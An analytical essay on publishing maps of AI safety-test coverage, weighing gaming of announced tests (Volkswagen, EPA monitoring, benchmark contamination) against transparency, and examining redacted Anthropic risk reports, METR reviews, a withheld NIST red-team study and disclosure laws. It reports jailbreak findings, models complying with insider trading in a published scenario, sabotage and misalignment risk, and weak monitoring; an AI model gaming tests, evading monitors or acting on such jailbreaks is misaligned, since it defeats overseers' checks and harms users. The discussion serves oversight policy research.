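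Before releasing the cell for fraud in Hausa, a publisher might recruit testers and agree with the developer on who will handle any failures. That could move the fix from month 18 to month 5. Without those arrangements, the outcome in the bottom row of the table is more likely. Attackers began exploiting five of the newly listed flaws in OpenEMR within a day. Casper and his colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response to most of the significant-risk findings they studied.

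## Whether developers would exploit a published map

Supporters of publication hope that a developer who sees an empty cell will work on it. A developer with little time or money could instead spend its safety budget on the cells that testers usually examine and neglect the rest. Schools and police forces face a similar problem when they decide whether to say in advance what they will check.

### When to announce a test

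Teachers who know what an exam will cover may teach only that. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked when this is a good reason to keep the contents secret, and compared the problem to policing speeding drivers. If a police force with few cars announces which roads it will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If it keeps the roads secret, drivers weigh the fine against the chance of meeting a patrol, and they speed on every road unless the fine is large enough to deter them.

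The best policy therefore depends on how hard it is to behave well and how much checking the authorities can do. For pupils who find learning hard, Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what the test requires. These pupils may learn more this way than they would have otherwise, even if, as some people object, they learn only what is on the test.

As a simplified example of this in AI, suppose a tester can examine 3 of 10 areas. Making each area safe costs the developer 1 unit, and the developer pays a penalty for each area that fails a test.

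If the tester chooses the three areas secretly and at random, each of the ten has a 30% chance of being chosen. With a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for neglecting an area is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. That is more than the cost of fixing it, so the developer fixes all ten. With a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than the cost of fixing, so the developer fixes none. If the tester announces the three areas, the developer fixes those three under either penalty and ignores the other seven.

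The tester could also publish a shortlist of five areas and secretly choose three of them to test. Each of the five then has a 60% chance of being tested, so even a penalty of 2 gives an expected penalty of 1.2 for neglecting an area, and the developer fixes all five.

| What the tester tells the developer | Areas fixed, penalty of 5 | Areas fixed, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
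| A shortlist of five, from which three will be tested | 5 | 5 |
| The three areas that will be tested | 3 | 3 |

The shortlist works because it concentrates a weak threat until it is strong enough to matter. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) similarly found, in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, that a police force trying to minimise crime may do best with random crackdowns (occasional periods of especially heavy enforcement).

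Expensive repairs have the same effect as small penalties. If making an area safe cost 2 instead of 1 and the penalty were 5, a developer would fix nothing if the choice of test areas were secret, but would still fix three areas if it were announced. The developer is then like the pupil who finds learning hard. This case probably fits self-harm tests in Hausa, which require people who speak the language, better than it fits another round of tests in English.

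It is hard to know which column of the table AI developers are in. A company that fails a test can lose customers and get bad publicity. But companies seldom responded publicly to the findings that Casper and his colleagues studied, which suggests that failing often does them little harm. If penalties are that low, keeping tests secret won't motivate a developer to fix much, and testers would do better to announce a few important areas.

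The example assumes that the developer cares only about penalties, that tests catch every unsafe area, and, most doubtfully, that the developer can pass a test only by making the area safe. Many developers have other reasons to make their models safe, so the example probably understates how much they would fix.

### Past coverage and the next test plan

Whether a map of past tests also works as an announcement depends on which areas testers examine next. Suppose the map shows that testers examined three of the ten areas last year, and the penalty is 5. The developer is about to train a new model and must pay again for each area it wants to keep safe.

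| Where testers go next | Cost of neglecting one of the 3 examined areas | Cost of neglecting one of the 7 empty areas | Areas the developer makes safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three areas | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Any three of the ten, chosen secretly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Any three of the seven empty areas, chosen secretly | 0 | 2.1 | 7 |

In the first row, publishing the map reveals the test plan. In the second, the developer can't learn anything about the next tests from the map, so publishing it doesn't put the tester at a disadvantage. Supporters of publication have the third row in mind, but it creates a new weakness, since the developer can neglect the three areas that testers used to examine. Testers can prevent this by retesting some of those areas without warning.

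Testers often repeat themselves. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for known dangers, so a developer could reasonably expect the next benchmark to resemble the last. A map would make this repetition easier to see, which would help developers who want to exploit it as well as testers who want to vary their tests.

Air monitoring by the US Environmental Protection Agency provides direct evidence of what happens when an inspector publishes its schedule in advance. At the end of each year, the agency posts a calendar of the days when monitors will sample the air for fine particles. Many monitors run only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days, using 13 years of satellite measurements.

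The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% in counties whose recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the same counties had recently had clean air. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and it disappeared around other sites after their monitors were retired. Local governments face penalties when a county breaks the limit, and on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

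The average effect is small, about the same size as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the response was largest in the places with the most to lose, which are the ones a regulator most needs to measure accurately. A published plan for testing AI would presumably tempt developers in the same way when they expected to fail. They might also gain more from it than a county does, because training a model for a known test has a lasting effect, whereas a county has to cut its pollution again every sixth day.

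### What the choice of tests gives away

Even a record of past tests can hint at where the problems are if the people who chose the tests already knew. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied this problem in defence against terrorism. A defender who knows which sites are vulnerable divides its resources among the sites. An attacker sees the allocation and chooses a target. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage if the attacker strikes there, but it may also show the attacker that the site is weak.

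The defender's best strategy in Powell's model depends on whether an extra dollar buys more protection at a weak site than at a strong one. If it doesn't, "secrecy concerns generally swamp vulnerability concerns", and the defender divides its resources the same way wherever the weaknesses are, so the attacker learns nothing about them from watching. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) describe this as a form of secrecy. If an extra dollar does buy more protection at the weak site, the defender may do better to spend it there openly.

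The most heavily tested cells on a map could reveal the most about where the weaknesses are. Suppose 10 of 100 cells are weak, and a developer's own staff suspect where some of the problems are. They test ten cells heavily, five of which are weak. A stranger who picked a cell at random would find a weak one 10% of the time, but one who picked from the heavily tested cells would find one 50% of the time, unless the developer had already fixed them.

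The problem arises only when the testers have private knowledge that a map could reveal. Developers who map their own tests have such knowledge, as do evaluators with inside access, but someone who compiles a map from published papers does not. Testers could choose tests by a rule that ignores their suspicions, such as the number of users in each language, but they would then test less where they expected trouble. They could instead test where they expect trouble and publish the map after fixing the failures. Attackers can also probe for weaknesses themselves, so hiding the pattern of tests protects less than similar secrecy would at a guarded building.

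*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) presents another model of defence, in which a defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended and may even turn down free protection for it. Extra protection at one location can push an attacker towards another that matters more. The model is a poor guide for AI developers, because a weak cell does not keep attackers away from the others. Someone who fails to get help with fraud in Hausa can try Swahili a minute later.

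### Passing without fixing anything

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company exploiting the difference between a test and normal use. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the United States in 2006 but realised that they could not both meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. So they wrote software that recognised "the standard published drive cycles", the fixed driving patterns regulators used in laboratory tests. The cars ran cleanly during those tests but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

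In the ten-area example, announcing a test at least gets the announced areas fixed. Volkswagen, however, found a cheaper way to pass than making a repair. If a developer could fake a pass for 0.2 instead of paying 1 for a real fix, announcing three areas would lead it to fake all three passes without improving anything.

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Penalties on that scale would deter most companies that expected to be caught, but Volkswagen had little reason to expect that the laboratory test would catch it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen then misled regulators about the cause for more than 18 months.

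Critics said the EPA's predictable tests had made cheating relatively easy (Krisher and Daly, Associated Press, 2015). That September, the agency warned manufacturers by letter that it might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles (Bunker, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, 2015). Chris Grundler, who headed the EPA office responsible, refused to describe the new tests, saying "They don't need to know" (Good Morning America, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

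The EPA kept its published test cycles, so manufacturers still knew the standard they had to meet, but it also added tests they could not predict. AI testers could do the same by publishing the hazards they care about and keeping the exact tests private.

Volkswagen used detailed knowledge of the test procedure to cheat on emissions tests. It would have learned nothing new from a public statement that the standard tests left out normal driving, but such a statement might have encouraged other researchers to test cars on the road.

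### Training on public tests

An AI developer can do well on a public test without intending to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text that may include the test's questions and answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using a well-known set of programming problems, which it had published only 18 months earlier, because the set was increasingly contaminated.

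The evidence for safety tests is similar but weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters meant to recognise harmful requests to chatbots. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of those written for the study. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

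Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop. But the new prompts also differed from the public ones, since many presented harmful requests as business or research. A filter that had never seen the public prompts might still have done worse on the new ones. There were only 145 new prompts, but sampling error can't explain a 57-point gap.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One widely used filter got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which came out after the filter. Young counted JailbreakBench among the public prompts because newer filters could have trained on it. Since the same test can be new to only some products, an evaluator has to compare its publication date with the date of each product's training data.

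*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, a system for rating how far people can rely on a benchmark. The team rated 26 benchmarks on five qualities, including longevity, or how well a benchmark's makers protect it from losing its value over time, for example by keeping developers from training on it. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, scored 75 out of 100 for longevity. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52 and the public version scored 9. None of the other 23 scored above 28, and six scored zero.

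These scores rate precautions, so they don't show how long a benchmark stayed useful. Some of the team had also helped create AILuminate, which came first. The team was able to compare models with people on seven benchmarks. Models improved comparatively little on the private ARC-AGI puzzles between 2019 and mid-2024, and faster on the other six, but McGregor and colleagues say seven benchmarks are far too few for a conclusion.

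*Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* describes an experiment by the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions. The researchers took a published scenario from 2024 in which a model comes under pressure to trade on inside information. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each version 100 times on every model.

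If developers had trained their models to pass the published test, the models should have done best on the original wording. Two of them did much worse on the original wording or close to it than on much shorter versions. Llama 3.3 went along with insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt but in only 1% on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 30% of runs on slightly shorter versions and 0% on much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. The researchers call the result "exactly the reverse" of what training to avoid the scenario would produce.

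The researchers suspect that the prompt entered the models' training data, although it included a marker string meant to help developers exclude it. They do not know why exposure would make a model behave worse. Unpublished versions of about the same length also caused more failures, so the scenario's length or detail may be part of the explanation. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026), the foundation's summary of the work, argues that publishing prompts lets people optimise against them. That may be true, but the experiment is evidence for a different point, that a single published prompt can give misleading results in either direction.

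### Test questions and lists of omissions

All of this evidence concerns test questions, which a developer can train on. An entry in a list of omissions, such as "nobody has tested self-harm in Hausa", contains no questions, answers or scoring rules to train on. To get a good result in that cell, a developer would first have to find or write a test, which is what the mapmaker wants someone to do.

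McGregor and colleagues make the same distinction in their advice to benchmark designers. They recommend keeping the tests more confidential, but say designers must state what a benchmark for general-purpose models rigorously covers, because no benchmark can cover everything. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precautions against defining their task too broadly. MLCommons follows both recommendations in its jailbreak benchmark, listing the kinds of attack it leaves out and keeping the attacks it uses private.

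Models may also learn from public documents how people test them, which is another reason to keep test details out of a published map.

A developer can still exploit a list of omissions by neglecting the cells on it. It already knows which tests it has run and can read what others have published, so the map mainly saves it the work of combining the two. The map may also make the developer more confident that nobody is about to check a particular cell, but that confidence could be wrong because testers may use the same map to choose what to test next.

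Developers may be more tempted to exploit the map by filling cells with poor tests. If buyers or regulators start counting filled cells, a developer could machine-translate twenty English questions into Hausa, run them once and claim to have tested the language. A mapmaker can make this harder by recording how many questions each test used, who wrote them and whether a native speaker checked them. Testers can also retest a filled cell with new questions, as the EPA did when it added unannounced tests to its published ones.

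## Who decides what is withheld, and how that is checked

A developer that decides which parts of a map to withhold may be tempted to hide more than safety requires. Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out passage contains a dangerous detail, a trade secret or an embarrassing gap, so they need some way to check why it was withheld.

AI companies already face this problem with their own safety reports. Anthropic has removed passages from several of its own, and has let METR read the full versions and comment publicly. This record makes Anthropic easier to criticise than a company that shows nobody its full reports.

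### Four questions about a redaction

Anthropic (2025) is a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act harmfully on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic said it removed some passages from the public version because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public to justify it. The company's technical staff and METR could read the full report.

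For the second reason, Anthropic weighed the private harm against the public benefit. It therefore asked METR to publicly judge the result on four points, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small passages on how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research |
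| Justification | Do the stated reasons apply? | Yes |
| Balance | Did Anthropic weigh its own interests fairly against the public's? | Yes; publishing the passages would have done little good, or some harm |
| Materiality | Do the missing passages affect METR's view of the report's claims? | Only some comparisons between models do |

METR also confirmed that the public version marks each redaction where it occurs, so readers know that Anthropic has not quietly changed the rest. Readers may still learn very little from a mark. For example, in the table of contents of another Anthropic risk report, an entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which does not give the appendix's subject.

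The missing comparisons between models mattered because they helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, but the report did not include the estimate itself.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them in the meantime. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist to confirm assumptions the review depended on. METR published the checklist questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

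The publisher of a map could list all forty cells of its grid, and an outside reader could confirm that the publisher had reported each one honestly, without revealing which are empty. This would at least stop the publisher from leaving out an awkward row.

It is harder to judge whether a redaction is material in a map than in a report. METR asked whether the redactions affected its own assessment. A map has many readers, and a missing entry on self-harm in Hausa matters to a Nigerian hospital but not to a French bank. Whoever checks a redacted map would have to ask which readers need the missing entry.

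### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR has reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports since then. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the later model Claude Opus 4.6, METR again read an unredacted version. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR drew partly on non-public information from a previous review, which is an advantage of using the same reviewer again.

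In 2025 these reviews dealt with what Anthropic could remove from its own report, and by the autumn of 2026 they also dealt with what it could remove from METR's.

| Review published | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full and public versions of the report, internal documents, interviews | Redact its own report | Removed small passages |
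| 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the August 2026 risk report | Veto METR's review or redact any part of it | Neither |
| 5 November 2026 | A private version of the same report and extensive other data | Redact any non-public information from METR's text | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In their October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic allowed all of this to be published. METR made minor changes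 to the review after hearing the company's comments but altered none of its conclusions.

So Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its reputation in this case. But it also removed examples from the public risk report, and whatever its reason, someone who read only that report would have thought the company's monitoring was better than it was.

A veto also makes the published reviews harder to interpret. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the two worst. The public sees eight, and each can truthfully include a statement that the company redacted nothing. Readers can't learn much from that statement unless they know how many reviews the company commissioned.

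### Conclusions without the evidence

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead read the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

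Three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative in reaching those conclusions.

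Readers know this because METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A developer gives up very little by granting these rights. Without them, readers might have thought a thinly supported conclusion was careless, or assumed that METR had never seen better evidence. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

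METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This is a reason to let more experts read the evidence, since a second expert helps much more when evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear.

Anthropic said it cut the confidential details because they might help other AI developers move faster. This explanation fits both a commercial motive and a safety motive. Keeping the details from competitors is worth money to Anthropic, and it also protects the public if faster AI development is dangerous. Both motives may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed if secrecy had cost it money.

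Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding gaps in a coverage map than for withholding research methods. A competitor could use details of Anthropic's research methods to build a better model, but learning that nobody had tested models for fraud in Hausa would not help it do so.

Anthropic's August report also shows that a public version can mislead even where nothing is visibly missing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private estimates of how much AI had sped up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor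 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the doubt, which matters when the estimate is so close to the threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone could leave doubt out of a map in the same way, by marking a cell "tested" in public when the private notes describe twenty poor questions. Only a person who compares the wording of both versions would notice.

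Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that trusted evaluators can replace public evidence at all. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't usually make structured claims that others could verify or falsify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Financial auditors apply rules that other accountants know and can dispute, but AI evaluators are still working out their rules, so a verdict alone gives other researchers little to check or improve.

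That objection seems right for judgements about catastrophic risk, but it has less force against a confidential check of a coverage map. A single honest outsider with access to the records could settle most of the factual questions, such as whether a developer has run a self-harm test in Hausa, how many questions it used and whether a native speaker read the answers. Cotra's objection still applies to deciding whether those tests were good enough, because that takes judgement.

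### Gaps that are missing from both versions

A reviewer who compares the full and public versions of a report can find only what the developer wrote down. Anthropic's February assessment of biological risk did not account for the contractor platforms that had been running without filters, a gap The Next Web later described. Comparing the two versions would not have revealed this gap, because the company had not noticed it.

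Sometimes the developer gives a count without saying what it covers. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about security incidents at Anthropic. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions the company had not fully answered. One was which time period, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

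Casar was in effect asking for a coverage map. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but it does not cover any kind of evaluation that the review left out. No redaction rule would have produced the answer, because the information was omitted rather than deleted.

Evaluators with inside access are better placed to notice omissions, but they may not be free to mention them. METR (2026) tells its staff to comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Staff may discuss specific points but should avoid sweeping statements. The rule is sensible, because companies won't give access to evaluators who talk loosely about what they see. But an evaluator who has seen a gap in testing may be less free to discuss it than an outsider who only suspects it, so METR's silence about a company does not imply approval.

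### Four ways to publish a review

Before evaluators work inside an AI company, both sides have to agree on what the public will learn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four options for reviews in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The last column below shows how each option would apply to gaps in testing.

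| Option | What the evaluators publish | What readers could learn about untested areas |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the review happened | Nothing |
| A statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | At most, the subject of the review |
| A summary | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Broad gaps, if the evaluators list them among the limitations |
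| A detailed report | All of that, plus methods, evidence and unresolved questions | Possibly the exact gaps |

Less disclosure makes developers more willing to take part, which matters while participation is voluntary. But Charnock and colleagues warn that stating only that a review took place could create a false sense of security if people take it as a sign that the developer did well. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

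An agreement can also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still requires someone to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Using the clause reduces a full report to the second option, but the required disclosure would solve part of the problem with the ten reviews. Readers would see eight reports and two bare statements, and could ask what happened in those two reviews, so the developer would face some scrutiny for suppressing a bad result.

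Charnock and colleagues build on a redaction proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

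Unfavourable findings are often commercially sensitive too. If a hospital learns that nobody has tested an assistant on self-harm in Hausa, it may buy a different one, and the developer could call that a commercial harm. To work, the rule needs a narrower definition of commercially sensitive information. It could cover only information that a competitor could use to build something. Information that would only help a customer decide not to buy would then still be published, and so would most entries on a coverage map.

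Existing agreements have been looser. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information apart from an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* without a right to approve the text. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not be sure where the gaps were.

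Developers also influence what the public learns before any report is written. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that chooses when to hold a review may wait until it expects a good result. If it can refuse access to certain records, the evaluators may never reach the worst areas. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they give the evaluators that reason. Refusals would be worth recording on a coverage map, because "the developer would not let anyone look" is different from "nobody has looked".

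Strict terms have drawbacks. Companies worry that a court could later demand documents they share with evaluators, and removing sensitive material from a long report takes staff time and can delay publication. A developer that finds the terms too harsh can also refuse to be reviewed. That is a good reason to start with modest requirements, but not to accept a veto that leaves no public record.

### The NIST report

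Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send a government body a largely unredacted report when a problem is especially serious or unresolved. Governments don't share a developer's commercial motives, but they do have other motives.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes official guidance on AI risks, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a program that generates video avatars, and a product meant to protect other AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. In Russian, Marathi, Telugu and Gujarati, for example,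 they could get Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups.

The teams completed a report, but NIST did not publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. One participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's hostility to diversity programmes. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department, to which it belongs, declined to comment.

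In *unofficial publication* (2025), a short personal note, a participant confirms that the report describing the group's exploits never came out. The participant dates the decision to January 2025 and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". The reason for the decision is less certain, because the evidence for it consists of anonymous accounts and a hint.

There was a respectable case for delay, because the report described 139 working methods against named products. But company representatives had attended the exercise, so the companies could start repairs at once, and nobody appears to have announced a publication date. Publishing other findings would not have carried the same danger. According to The Decoder, participants found some categories in NIST's own framework too vague to use, and anyone relying on that framework to decide what counts as tested would have wanted to know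 this. NIST could have published that criticism while withholding the methods.

The Trump administration's AI action plan, released in July 2025, called for the same kind of testing, but the government had withheld the report that other testers could have used as a worked example.

No rule required NIST to tell anyone that a finished report existed, and the public learned of it mainly because people talked to a journalist in August 2025. If the participants had held the rights that METR later negotiated, they could have announced months earlier that they had written a report and that the government was withholding it. A publisher who plans to leave the sensitive part of a map with a government institute, as some partial-release schemes propose, should agree beforehand on who may speak publicly if the institute says nothing.

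### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can change them more easily than it could change a law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has sections on redactions and on choosing external reviewers, but the company wrote it and has revised it repeatedly since 2023.

California's SB 53 lets developers of the most powerful models redact the safety documents it requires them to publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the published and unredacted versions later. But the developer alone makes the initial decision, and the law does not assign an outside reader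 such as METR to check it.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives a developer's safety reports in full, except where national security law requires removals. The public gets summaries at most, from which the developer may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The regulator therefore has a chance to catch self-serving redactions, but buyers have to trust it to do so.

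Rules for developers are also starting to include outside checks. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code asks developers to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year.

None of these provisions makes a developer list what it did not test. In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. If the framework never mentions multi-turn attacks in Hausa, the developer can pass the audit without anyone recording that those attacks were not tested. The rules also focus on catastrophic or systemic risks, so they apply to the chemical-weapons row of the grid but largely leave out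 self-harm.

A legislature could close much of this gap by adding a short requirement that each developer state, for every hazard in its framework, which languages and types of attack it has tested and which it has not. The developer could still redact an entry on the usual grounds, but it would have to mark the redaction and show the full list to the regulator or an independent reviewer. A developer that had tested only in English could comply by saying so in one sentence, which would still be useful to buyers.
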